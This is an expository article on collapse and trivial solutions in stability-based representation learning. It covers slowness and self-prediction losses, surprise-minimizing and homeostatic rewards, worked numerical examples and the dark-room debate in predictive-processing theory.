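# Collapse in stability-based representation learning: trivial solutions and the objectives that prevent them

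## Stability as a training objective and as a reward

Stability-based representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to summarize what it senses by quantities that stay the same, or change predictably, from one moment to the next. In *Slow Feature Analysis*, Wiskott (2003) cites a 1989 description of the idea by Geoffrey Hinton and several models from the early 1990s. Related work uses stability as a reward, so that an agent receives more reward when its surroundings or its own body remain in a familiar condition.

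Both uses share a defect: useless solutions can satisfy them. A summary that never changes is perfectly stable, and so is the experience of a robot that parks in front of a blank wall. Practical methods therefore combine a stability objective with something that prevents such trivial solutions, and much of the research concerns how to prevent them.

### A robot in a room

Suppose a small wheeled robot with a camera is in a room with a table, a door, a ball that someone occasionally kicks, and a window with a tree outside. At each time step t, the camera produces an observation o(t), which here is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, or 12,288 numbers. An encoder f, usually a neural network, turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, z(t) = f(o(t)). Sixty-four numbers would be plenty for this room. This list is the representation, which many papers call the embedding or the latent state.

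A policy maps the representation to an action a(t), such as a ten-degree turn to the left. The action changes the world, the camera takes the next image, and the loop repeats. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a version in which the agent also carries a memory from step to step, because one image of a door might come from several places. The robot here uses only the current image.

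A loss is a number that measures how badly the networks do on a batch of data, and training lowers it. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if each adjustable weight in a network changed slightly. Each training step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count less.

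After training, a researcher can fit a small model, called a probe, to the frozen representation to test whether it contains a given fact, such as the ball's position. If the probe does no better than guessing, the encoder has probably discarded the position, or has stored it in a form that such a small model cannot extract.

### Why anyone wants stability

Wiskott observes that the objects around us change over several seconds, while the response of a single receptor in the retina changes much faster, because a small eye movement can put a different patch of the scene in front of it. A sensory system has access only to this fast signal, but the things worth knowing mostly change slowly. Wiskott reasons that a system that extracts slowly varying features "in a nontrivial way" has probably found a useful description of the environment, one that also holds when the image shifts, rotates or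 changes scale. In the robot's room, the table stays in the same place for hours, while a pixel on its edge changes from brown to white when the camera turns by a degree.

*Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression* (2020) cites earlier work that gives the argument some biological support: features learned by a non-linear version of the method share many characteristics with complex cells in the primary visual cortex. Still, the argument is a heuristic, because the slowest features aren't always the most useful. The colour of the wall changes even more slowly than the position of the table, but the robot has no use for it, and the kicked ball may be the one thing worth tracking even though it crosses the room in a second.

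Planning is a separate reason to predict representations instead of images. A robot that has to reach the door can compare sequences of actions before moving if it has a world model, a network that predicts what each action would lead to. Predicting whole images is a poor way to build one. Murphy describes the problem as objective mismatch, where a model of limited capacity may lower its squared error more by getting the background right than by getting a small moving object right, even when only the object matters for control. For example, a tree in the background might fill a thousand pixels, while the ball the robot has to track fills forty. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) criticizes pixel reconstruction for the same reason. Like much recent work, it uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the next representation and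 never reconstructs the image. The planner then handles 64 numbers per step, and the model has to predict only the information the encoder kept.

### Stability as a loss: slowness and self-prediction

The simplest stability objective penalizes any movement of the representation between consecutive time steps:

slowness loss = mean of ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖²

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so the formula squares the change in each component, adds up the squares and averages over time. Suppose one candidate component is the brightness of a single pixel, which jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as the camera pans and contributes 0.36. Another is the robot's distance from the door as a fraction of the room's length, which changes by 0.01 in the same step and contributes 0.0001. Training on this loss thus pushes the encoder away from raw brightness and towards position.

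Slow feature analysis is the classic method built on this loss. *Slow feature analysis* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) describes an algorithm that expands the input non-linearly, then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest and least variation, to the expanded signal and its time derivative. The procedure is guaranteed to find the slowest features within the chosen family of functions. Wiskott's statement of the problem also requires each output to have zero mean and unit variance over time, and different outputs to be uncorrelated. Without these constraints, a constant output would minimize the loss. The constraints are one of several possible remedies. *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective* (Schüler and Wiskott, 2025) derives a softer variant in which a reconstruction loss replaces them and slowness becomes a regularizer, an extra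 term added to the main loss.

Slowness has an obvious cost for a robot that moves. Every turn of the camera changes what is in view, and the loss counts that change against the encoder even though the robot caused it and could have foreseen it. Self-prediction removes the penalty on foreseeable change. A second network, the predictor P, takes the current representation and the action and outputs a guess at the next representation:

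self-prediction loss = mean of ‖P(z(t), a(t)) − z(t+1)‖²

If P ignored the action and copied z(t), this would be the slowness loss, so slowness is the special case where the only available prediction is "no change". With a trained P, the representation can change a lot from step to step without raising the loss, as long as the current representation and the action determine the next one. Ivashkov and colleagues state this requirement as a consistency condition. Encoding the image taken after a camera turn should give the same result as encoding the image taken before it and then applying the predictor for that turn.

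Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version without the action input, in which the agent follows one fixed policy and P models the resulting transitions. They also trace the weakness of self-prediction to its target. When a model predicts the next image, the correct answer comes from the camera. In self-prediction, the same encoder produces both the predictor's input and the target, so training can reduce the loss by making the target easier to predict. Tang and colleagues contrast this with value learning, where a network estimates future reward. Value learning also uses the network's own later output as part of its target, but each target includes the immediate reward, which comes from the environment. The self-prediction loss has no comparable term, and an encoder that gives every image the same z brings it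 to zero.

### Stability as a reward: surprise and homeostasis

An agent can also receive its reward for stability directly. The best-known example in machine learning is surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, which Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, propose as a way to get useful behaviour without any task. The agent fits a probability model p to the states it has visited so far in the current episode. It then acts, arrives in a new state s(t), and collects

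reward = log p(s(t))

before adding s(t) to the history and refitting the model. Familiar states have high probability and earn more. The policy receives the model's current parameters as an extra input, along with the number of steps so far, since the reward for a given state depends on what the agent has experienced up to then.

An agent can increase this reward by moving to states that are likely under the current model or by making the model narrower. For example, if the model is a bell curve over a single variable with a standard deviation of 1, a state at the centre gets a reward of −0.92 and a state two units away gets −2.92. If the agent stays near the centre long enough for the fitted standard deviation to shrink to 0.1, the reward at the centre rises to +1.38. The agent's actions therefore change both the state and the model that scores later states. Berseth and colleagues show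 that maximizing the summed reward lowers an upper bound on the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how spread out their distribution is. A good policy may accept some surprise early on. In their example, a robot in changeable weather builds a shelter, where the inside is unfamiliar at first but monotonous afterwards.

In Tetris, where blocks pile up unless the player clears them, an agent rewarded only for stability reached near-perfect play after 3,000 epochs of training. It had no deaths, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for dying. However, Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disorderly by themselves, and they say that the method may find low-entropy behaviour trivially in static ones, of which a dark, quiet room is an example.

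Homeostatic reward is modeled on physiology. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) describe an animal's internal state as a set of regulated variables, such as body temperature and glucose, each with a setpoint. The drive is the distance from the setpoints, and an event's reward is how much it reduces the drive. A meal therefore rewards a hungry animal but punishes an overfed one. For the robot, the variables might be battery charge and motor temperature.

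Keramati and Gutkin prove that, under this definition, the behaviour that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted deviations from the setpoint. The result depends on discounting because, without it, the penalty for drifting away and the reward for coming back cancel exactly, no matter when the return happens. The total reward then depends only on where the internal state starts and ends. A robot that let its battery run almost flat and recharged at the last minute would score the same as one that kept its battery full throughout.

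The agent has no direct control over these variables. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out that its actions mainly affect the external world and regulate its internal state only by bringing it to the right resources. The robot, for example, has to drive to the charger to fill its battery. In simulations they cite, agents learned whole-body movement as a side effect of having to find food.

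The two rewards are more similar than they look. Keramati and Gutkin note that the drive can be read as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in its present state. They differ in where the preferred state comes from. In the homeostatic case, a designer or evolution sets it, while in *SMiRL* it comes from the agent's own history within the episode, which the agent influences.

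### Changing the encoder and changing the behaviour

Slowness and self-prediction are losses whose gradients update only the encoder and the predictor. For example, Ivashkov and colleagues train on a fixed store of recorded transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image, with no rewards and no knowledge of the policy that collected them. Training the encoder does not change these recordings. A reward, by contrast, changes the policy. This changes what the robot does and which images the camera takes, and therefore the data on which every other part of the system trains next.

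A stability objective can therefore fail in two places, the encoder and the policy. Each failure is a trivial solution, a setting that scores perfectly on the objective but is useless for anything else. For the encoder, the extreme case is complete collapse, where every observation gets the same representation z, however much the room varies. For the policy, it is inert behaviour, such as parking in front of the wall, where the camera's input has almost no variation for even an excellent encoder to represent.

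A counterweight is any added objective, constraint or training rule that makes trivial solutions score poorly or keeps training from reaching them. A counterweight for the encoder need not do anything about the policy. In some of the experiments in *SMiRL*, the agent compresses its observations with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing its input from a short code, and computes surprise on the code. The reconstruction loss works against collapse, since a constant code cannot reproduce different images. But it does not make the wall any less rewarding, because the wall is easy to reconstruct and just as unsurprising as before. A counterweight for the policy may likewise do nothing about the encoder. A bonus for visiting new places would send the robot around the room and fill its memory with varied images, but an encoder that maps all of them to one point would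 still have a slowness loss of zero.

The encoder and the policy still affect each other. If the policy takes the representation as input, changing the encoder changes behaviour even when the reward formula stays the same. If the reward also depends on z, training the encoder changes the reward for a given scene. Berseth and colleagues concede that this could in theory upset convergence, but report that the learned representation improved performance in practice. Full collapse would be worse, because a surprise reward computed from a constant z is the same for every action and gives the policy nothing to learn from. The policy can also harm the encoder by collecting uninformative data. A robot that has spent a week facing the wall has recorded nearly identical images, and no constraint on the encoder will recover the door's position from them.

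## Finding the solutions that encode nothing or ignore the input

A designer can look for trivial solutions before training. In the substitution check, the designer replaces the encoder with one that outputs a constant, optimizes every other trained part for that constant, and computes the loss. If the loss is as low as it can go, the objective does not favor a useful encoder over the constant one.

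A constant encoder brings both the slowness loss and the self-prediction loss to zero. Ivashkov and colleagues point out that giving the predictor the action doesn't prevent this, because the predictor can ignore the action and output the same constant. A reconstruction loss does penalize a constant code. The best the decoder can then do is output the average image, which leaves an error equal to the full variance of the pixels, the most that a useful encoder could remove.

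A system with memory needs another substitution. Suppose the robot keeps an internal state h and updates it by

h(t+1) = U h(t) + V o(t+1)

where the matrix U carries the old state forward and the matrix V, the input weights, brings in the new image. Now set V to zero, so that the state never reads the camera. If U is zero as well, the state soon becomes zero and stays there. If U is the identity, the state keeps its starting value forever. Both give a slowness loss of zero.

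Self-prediction also allows trivial solutions that change over time. When V is zero, the predictor can copy the update rule, P(h, a) = U h, and its error is exactly zero for any U. For example, the state might be a pair of numbers that moves around a circle by six degrees per step, like the second hand of a clock. At radius 1, its slowness loss is small, about 0.011 per step, while its self-prediction loss is zero. Over a full turn, both numbers vary considerably and are uncorrelated, so a designer who checked only for constant outputs would not notice that the state contains no information about the room.

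*Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) describes two related failures in a model that represents each observation by probabilities over hidden states. In single-state collapse, the model assigns every observation to the same state. In uniform-assignment collapse, it spreads the probability for every observation evenly over all the states. The predictions are consistent in both cases, and in uniform-assignment collapse the model even uses all its states equally on average.

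### Kinds of collapse

The constant encoder from the substitution check is an example of complete collapse. *iQRL* (2024), a reinforcement learning paper, defines dimensional collapse as representations spanning only a lower-dimensional part of the available space. If all 64 numbers in the robot's representation were multiples of its distance from the door, each would vary from image to image, but together they would encode only that distance. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) notes that measuring the variance of each number separately misses this kind of collapse.

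Preventing complete collapse doesn't always prevent dimensional collapse. Contrastive training pushes the representations of different images apart, so they can't all be identical. But when *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) applied a standard contrastive method to ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the 128-dimensional embeddings didn't vary along some directions.

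Whether unused dimensions do any harm depends on what information is missing. As *iQRL* points out, a representation is often meant to have fewer dimensions than the observation, so unused dimensions aren't obviously a problem for an agent. A robot that only needs to know its position on the floor could manage with two dimensions of a 64-dimensional representation.

Feature suppression is the loss of particular facts from a representation that otherwise varies with the input. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) demonstrates it with images of one dot on a noisy background, where each action moves the dot. In some runs the noise changed at every frame, while in others it stayed fixed for all 17 frames of a sequence and changed only between sequences. Two JEPA variants, both with safeguards against complete collapse, were trained on a million sequences. A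 linear probe could then recover the dot's position from their representations when the noise changed at every frame, but not when it stayed fixed. Tuning the variants separately for each noise level did not fix this.

The fixed noise is a more attractive target because it is perfectly stable within a sequence but differs between sequences, so an encoder that copies it doesn't look collapsed. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, call this slow-feature collapse and define it as a representation that depends only on content that stays constant within an episode. They measure it by the share of the representation's variance that occurs within episodes, where zero means full slow-feature collapse. In a version of the dot experiment with three dots, they report a probe error of 0.066 for a stationary dot and 0.277 for the dot that the agent controlled, compared with 0.235 for chance.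 A contrastive objective doesn't prevent the problem by itself. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) found that two contrastive architectures also encoded slow noise and missed the dynamics.

The suppressed feature may be the one that matters most. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, cite a world model for the video game Pong that encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball. They argue that a feature's own speed and predictability don't alone determine whether it is worth encoding, because features can help predict one another. A traffic light may change unpredictably and still be worth encoding if its colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. In their experiments, where the representation was too small to hold everything, an unpredictable feature became easier to read out as it became more useful for predicting the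 others. Their account also implies that encoding an unpredictable feature that helps predict nothing else only adds error, even if a later task depends on that feature.

A good probe result for one feature is weak evidence that a model encodes other features. A world model may encode a ball's position but not its velocity, which a single frame doesn't show. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports that probe scores for position stay high whether or not velocity is identifiable.

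A recurrent state with zero input weights fits none of these descriptions well. The clock-like state uses both of its dimensions, keeps changing, and represents the same image differently at different times. Its identifying feature is that the camera has no influence on it. In a milder form, the state encodes the first image of an episode and ignores the rest. It would record the colour of the wall and differ between rooms, but it would never register a kick of the ball. The formulas show that these solutions are available, but not how often training finds them.

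### A worked example with three signals

A very small model makes it possible to follow the whole process by hand. Each observation consists of three independent signals with mean 0 and variance 1:

- The background b takes a new value at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end.
- The position p follows p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + a(t), where the action a(t) is random with mean 0 and variance 0.19.
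- The noise n takes a fresh value at every step.

The variance of 0.19 keeps the variance of p at 1, since 0.9² + 0.19 = 1. In the robot's room, b could be the colour of the wall, p the robot's position along a track, and n the flicker of the camera sensor. The encoder has one output and three adjustable weights:

z = w_b b + w_p p + w_n n

To find the slowness loss, add up how much each signal moves in one step. The background doesn't move. The mean squared change in p is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, because successive positions have a correlation of 0.9. Successive noise values have no correlation, so their mean squared change is 1 + 1 = 2. Therefore

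slowness loss = 0.2 w_p² + 2 w_n²

Any encoder with w_p = w_n = 0 achieves the lowest possible loss, whatever the value of w_b. If w_b is also zero, then z = 0 and the collapse is complete. If w_b is nonzero, the representation varies between episodes but does not encode position, which is slow-feature collapse.

Gradient descent converges directly to this solution. The gradient with respect to w_p is 0.4 w_p, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight shrinks by 4% per step. The gradient for w_n is 4 w_n, so that weight shrinks by 40% per step. The gradient for w_b is zero, so that weight keeps its initial value. The table shows a run in which all three weights start at 1. The last column gives the share of the variance in position that a linear probe could recover from z.

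| Step | w_b | w_p | w_n | Loss | Position recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 43% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.006 | 0.088 | 31% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.000 | 0.0034 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.00006 | 0.03% |

The representation improves at first, because the noise disappears faster than the position. From step 3 to step 100 the loss falls smoothly by a further factor of about 4,000, while z loses nearly all its information about the position. The loss has no term that rises when z loses information about p, so it falls whether training removes the noise or the position. A falling loss is therefore not evidence of learning when the substitution check has already found a trivial solution.

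Many training recipes also include weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Here it would shrink w_b too and complete the collapse. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (2022) explains that, in linear models, complete collapse occurs when the origin, where all weights are zero, becomes an isolated local minimum. In the worked example without weight decay, the minima form a line along the w_b axis, which includes the origin. Weight decay raises the loss everywhere on that line except at the origin, so the origin becomes the only minimum.

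Self-prediction, by contrast, does not penalize an encoder for keeping the position. Suppose the predictor is P(z, a) = c z + d a, with c and d adjustable. If the encoder keeps only the position, then c = 0.9 and d = w_p predict the next representation exactly, and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero if the encoder keeps only the background, with c = 1 and d = 0, or if z = 0. Only encoding the noise adds to the loss, because the best prediction of a fresh random value is its mean, which leaves an error of w_n².

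This agrees with a theorem of Zhang and colleagues that the prediction error can reach zero exactly when the current representation and the action determine the next one. The theorem doesn't determine which zero-error encoder training will find. In this example, an encoder with w_b = w_p = 1 and no noise has a loss of 0.005, because the predictor can't determine from one number how much of it is background that will stay and how much is position that will decay. Training can remove this error by dropping either signal, or reduce it by shrinking both weights.

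Tang and colleagues observed this kind of drift in simulations of 100 random environments. They started with a representation whose two components were orthogonal, so neither duplicated the other. When they trained it on the full gradient of the self-prediction loss, the components began to line up.

### How collapse sets in during training

The substitution check proves that a trivial solution exists, but training may not reach it. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) study what drives training towards collapse and how long collapse takes. Their setting is classification, but unusually, the labels have trainable embeddings. One network encodes an image, another encodes its label, and the loss is the squared distance between the two outputs. The loss is zero if both networks always output the same constant.

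They trained one such pair on handwritten digits (MNIST) and another on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). In both cases, accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, although longer training normally improves it. The loss kept falling throughout. Late in training, it fell in parallel with the smallest distance between any two label embeddings, which suggests that by then the loss was improving mainly because the label embeddings were moving closer together.

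To explain this, Yao and colleagues drop the networks and treat every embedding as a point that can move freely. Gradient descent pulls each sample towards its label and each label towards its samples. If every sample belongs to exactly one label, the classes never interact. Each class gathers at a point that depends on where its members started, and the classes stay apart, even though the loss would also be zero if they all gathered at the same point. However, this separation comes only from the random starting positions. With 1,000 samples per class and starting coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, their formula implies that the classes have a spread of only about 0.03 in each coordinate.

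Frustration changes the outcome. In their usage it means the fraction r of samples that the system cannot classify consistently, whether because of bad data, wrong labels or a network with too little capacity. The model represents them as samples that the loss pulls towards all labels at once. Such a sample comes to rest at the average of the labels, which can be written v̄. A label v_i comes to rest at the average of its own samples, of which a fraction 1 − r sit at v_i and a fraction r sit at v̄:

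v_i = (1 − r) v_i + r v̄

Subtracting (1 − r) v_i from both sides leaves r v_i = r v̄. For any r above zero, every label must therefore equal the common average v̄, which is complete collapse. Given unlimited time, this happens even if only one sample in a thousand is ambiguous.

The time to collapse depends on r. If samples approach their labels at a rate γ, the labels approach each other at the slower rate γr. With 5% frustration (r = 0.05), collapse takes about 20 times as long as fitting. This delay explains why accuracy rises and then falls, and why a short run can look healthy only because it ended before the collapse. As r grows, the fitting and collapse stages merge.

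Yao and colleagues then added back a simple encoder, a linear map from 64 input numbers to 5, and found a separate cause of collapse that doesn't require frustration. If all embeddings shrink by a factor k, the squared error shrinks by k². A linear map generally can't place every sample exactly on its label, so some error remains, and training can keep reducing it by shrinking everything. The classes keep their relative arrangement, so a classifier that ignores scale would still work, but the distances between them shrink towards zero.

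The worked example shows something like both effects. Under the slowness objective, the motion of p causes error whenever w_p is above zero, so training shrinks w_p. Under self-prediction with the action, an encoder that keeps only the position has no error left for shrinking to reduce. By analogy, collapse should be most likely where the predictor can't fully predict what the encoder keeps, which is nearly always the case with camera images.

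But this is an analogy, because Yao and colleagues align samples with labels and don't train anything for stability over time. They also note that their model uses full-batch gradient descent without momentum or weight decay, and that it isn't well suited to studying accuracy directly because its samples converge to single points. The model's most useful prediction for stability objectives is probably the delay, which implies that early measurements can't rule out a later collapse.

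### Stability that comes from accumulation

A representation can also grow more stable without any training. *Representation Stability in a Minimal Continual Learning Agent* (Subramanian, 2026) describes a program that runs at intervals and reads a growing collection of texts. Its state is a vector of how many times each word has occurred so far. The program scales this vector to length 1 and compares it with the previous state by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the word proportions haven't changed and 0 if the two states share no words.

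The similarity rose over the first runs, dropped at run 5 when Subramanian added a long document from an unrelated field, and then rose again to 0.998. Subramanian interprets this as a shift from a plastic to a stable regime, followed by controlled adaptation and recovery, and argues that the scaling removes the effect of document volume. The published word counts can be used to test this interpretation.

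| Run | Words added | Share of all words so far | Similarity to previous state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 44% | 0.941 |
| 3 | 33 | 28% | 0.976 |
| 4 | 34 | 22% | 0.987 |
| 5 | 240 | 61% | 0.896 |
| 6 | 37 | 9% | 0.983 |
| 7 | 34 | 7% | 0.996 |
| 8 | 33 | 7% | 0.998 |

Ranking the runs from the smallest share of new words to the largest gives the same order as ranking them from most to least similar, except that runs 4 and 6 swap places. Run 6 is also the only run where the content clearly affects the similarity, presumably because the texts returned to the old subject just after the unrelated document had come to dominate the counts. The drop at run 5 is hard to interpret because the document was both unfamiliar and about seven times as long as the others.

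Accumulation alone would make the similarity rise. Suppose the program reads documents of equal length and similar make-up that have no words in common. After t documents, the next one gives a similarity of √(t/(t+1)), which is 0.71 at the second run and 0.94 at the eighth. The state would look more and more stable although every document was entirely new. Scaling the state to length 1 does not prevent this, because each new document is still a smaller fraction of the total than the last. The level of Subramanian's values is higher than this, so the texts clearly share vocabulary, but the upward trend is very weak evidence about the texts.

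If a robot's internal state were the running average of all its camera images, then after 10,000 steps a new image would move that average by only one ten-thousandth of the difference between them. The slowness loss would be close to zero, and a kicked ball would barely change the state. The state still depends on the input, so a check for zero input weights would miss the problem. Running the same encoder on an equal amount of unrelated input, and counting only the stability above that baseline, would expose it.

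## When a stability reward makes the agent do nothing

An agent rewarded for stability can remove change from its observations before they reach the encoder. The substitution check also works on policies. It keeps the encoder, replaces the policy with one that always outputs the same action, and computes the reward. If that reward is the maximum possible, the objective does not favor a useful policy over an inert one.

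### An inert policy in the three-signal example

In the worked example with background b, position p and noise n, a faithful encoder, z = p, stores the position exactly and drops the background and noise. The policy's reward at each step is the negative squared change in z, so the best possible reward is zero. Under the example's random actions, the mean squared change is 0.2 per step, so the total reward for a 100-step episode is about −20.

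If the agent chooses a = 0 at every step, the position follows p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) and falls below 10% of its starting value after 22 steps (0.9²² = 0.098). Starting from p = 1, the penalty is 0.01 on the first step and about 0.0001 on the 23rd. The total penalty is at most 0.053, however long the episode lasts. The encoder still works correctly, and a probe could read the position from z without error.

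The agent earns even more reward by holding still. With a(t) = 0.1 p(t), the action exactly cancels the decay, so the position never changes and the reward is zero from the first step. The reward is the same whichever position the agent holds.

A self-prediction reward has a different effect because the predictor takes the action as input. With c = 0.9 and d = 1, it predicts the next position perfectly whatever the robot does, so the robot earns the same reward whether it moves or stays still. Staying still earns more as soon as movement has any unpredictable effect. Suppose the wheels slip, so that each action misses its intended size by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10% of that size. The best predictor then has an expected squared error of 0.01 a², which is zero only when a = 0. A robot with a camera nearly always has this problem, because turning reveals parts of the room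 that the current image doesn't show.

The log-probability reward in *SMiRL* has no upper limit here. If the model is a bell curve over positions, random actions give an average reward of about −1.42 per step. With a = 0 and a start at p = 1, the reward reaches 0.54 after 100 steps and 1.70 after 1,000, because the bell curve narrows as more of the history lies near zero. A lower limit on the fitted standard deviation would cap the reward, but doing nothing would still give the maximum reward.

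### Training the encoder and the policy together

The encoder and the policy can also train on the same stability objective. To see what happens, let w be the weight that the encoder gives to the position. Let the policy adjust only the size of its random actions, and call the resulting standard deviation of the position s. Then

slowness loss = 0.2 w² s²

The loss is zero if w = 0, where the encoder ignores the position, and also if s = 0, where the robot has stopped. The gradient is 0.4 w s² for the encoder and 0.4 w² s for the policy. The encoder's gradient vanishes as s approaches zero, and the policy's vanishes as w does, so if one part fails first, the loss stops training the other.

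The learning rates, which set how far each part moves per training step, determine which part fails. If both parts follow their gradients in small steps, with learning rates η_w for the encoder and η_s for the policy, the quantity w²/η_w − s²/η_s stays constant. If w and s both start at 1 and the encoder learns ten times as fast as the policy, w falls to zero while s only falls to 0.95. The representation is then empty, and the robot moves almost as much as before. If the policy instead learns ten times as fast as the encoder, the robot stops and w ends at 0.95. The loss reaches zero in both cases, so the loss curve doesn't show whether the representation is empty or the robot has stopped.

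No published experiment appears to have trained an encoder and a policy on one stability objective and measured both failures. The learned-representation runs in *SMiRL* come close, but their encoder was trained on reconstruction. We therefore don't know which failure comes first in real networks, and the calculation above is only a guide because it reduces each network to one number. An experiment would also have to test the encoder on images collected by a different policy, because if the robot has stopped in front of a wall, we can't tell from its own recordings whether the encoder still represents the door.

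### Environments where doing nothing is not stable

Changing one number in the example removes the inert solution. If the position follows p(t+1) = 1.1 p(t) + a(t), any displacement grows by 10% per step unless the agent acts. With a = 0, the position is about eight times its starting value after 22 steps, and the squared change per step has grown by a factor of about 66. To keep the position constant, the policy has to choose a(t) = −0.1 p(t), which requires information about p. A stability reward therefore trains a skill, provided that the reward is computed from the position itself or from an encoder that can't discard it. If the same objective also trains the encoder, z = 0 is still a perfect solution.

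The environments in *SMiRL* are of this kind. Besides Tetris, Berseth and colleagues trained agents in the shooting game Doom, in a maze with enemies, and on a simulated humanoid that had to avoid falling. In each environment, falling blocks, hostile agents or gravity push the agent out of its familiar states unless it acts. Adding the reward for avoiding surprise to an ordinary task reward also sped up learning.

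These results depend on disorder coinciding with failure. In Tetris, a badly filled board is both unfamiliar and close to losing, so an agent that avoids unfamiliar boards also avoids losing. Disorder and failure coincide less often for the robot in the room. Someone occasionally kicks the ball, which makes the camera's input less predictable, but the robot can make it predictable again by turning towards the wall. An unstable environment is a safeguard only if the agent can't escape the instability more easily than it can control it.

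### The dark room problem

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about the same failure in animals. Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that organisms perceive and act to minimize free energy, an upper bound on the surprise of their sensations under their own model of the world. Critics replied that life would be least surprising in a dark, unchanging room, and animals don't live like that. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the dispute as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark).

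Thornton's objection is a dilemma about where the probabilities come from. If they are the frequencies of raw sensory data, an agent does best by blocking its senses or by going to the nearest dark room and never moving again. If the agent may bring any interpretation of the world to its data, the dark room is no longer the best choice, but almost any behaviour then counts as reducing surprise, which makes the hypothesis true by definition.

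Friston answers that the principle concerns H(s|m), the average surprise of the sensory input under the organism's model m. A dark room minimizes a different quantity, the input's entropy H(s), which measures how varied the input is. For example, suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and each of ten kinds of lit scene 9.9%. Darkness then has a surprise of 4.6 (using natural logarithms) and any lit scene has 2.3. A permanently dark room has zero entropy, but this agent finds it twice as surprising as a varied, well-lit one and should leave. Friston adds that some animals are dark-room agents, having evolved to live in caves.

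The distinction shows that an agent can minimize surprise and still be active. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* goes further and treats the problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". But the reply works only if the agent's expectations are hard to revise. Suppose the agent treats its probabilities as a tally of 100 past observations and adds each new one. After nine steps in the dark, it has counted darkness ten times, slightly more than the 9.9 for each kind of lit scene, so darkness has become the least surprising observation. The model in *SMiRL* adapts to the episode in much this way. A homeostatic setpoint can keep an agent out of the dark room indefinitely because it doesn't adapt.

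Thornton's best illustration is a set of four "cambots", robots that are supposed to film football matches. All of them minimize surprise and differ only in how they calculate probabilities. A pink blob then appears in the corner of the image:

- The first robot bases its probabilities on light and solid objects. It moves around to sharpen the blob's outline and crashes into a barrier.
- The second uses the statistics of images, among which blobs are normal, and does nothing.
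- The third expects every patch to have texture. It wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- The fourth understands football, recognizes the blob as an elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Each robot follows its objective correctly, but the resulting behavior is of little use for filming football. Friston replies that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark is not satisfied, because comparing models requires first specifying a niche and a period over which to average, and he doesn't see how the free energy principle supplies either.

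*The Problems with Prediction* separates three concerns: whether the theory in its general form has any empirical content, whether it can specify the niche an organism moves to occupy, and whether it can account for exploration within that niche. Friston answers the concern about the niche by building the niche into the model. This makes the concern about empirical content harder to answer, because the model can now contain whatever the behaviour requires.

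Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that hunger would not drive the agent out of a dark room, because hunger there is highly predictable. They cite the philosopher Colin Klein's remark that he could lie with his eyes shut and foresee that he would get hungrier and then die. Prediction error alone gives him no reason to get up. They also doubt that exploration fully explains why an agent would leave. Leaving the room may reduce later errors, but people also dance and ride rollercoasters, which don't obviously serve that purpose.

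The remaining option is self-prediction, in a different sense from the training loss of the same name. An agent might predict "I don't linger in dark rooms" and leave to make this true. Sun and Firestone grant that this solves the problem, but they worry that it would explain any behaviour. They compare it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because doing so is self-reinforcing, which the linguist Noam Chomsky objected was either false or trivially true. Sun and Firestone also point out that a thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can remove the error by drinking or by giving up the prediction, and giving it up may well be easier. Making the prediction unrevisable would prevent this, but people do refuse water when it is unsafe or when they are fasting.

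In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) try to fill this gap with optimistic predictions. They propose that an organism keeps expecting adequate glucose even during a famine. In their reply to critics, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone say that on this account the error from unmet predictions builds up, and the agent can reduce it by acting to make them come true. When predictions conflict, the organism gives up the one with lower precision, meaning the one it is less confident in. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that a hunger striker's ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than the bodily ones. They consider the account testable because everything else must follow once a researcher has specified the organism, its niche and its initial expectations. This is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but only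 if the researcher has evidence for those expectations beyond the behaviour they are meant to explain.

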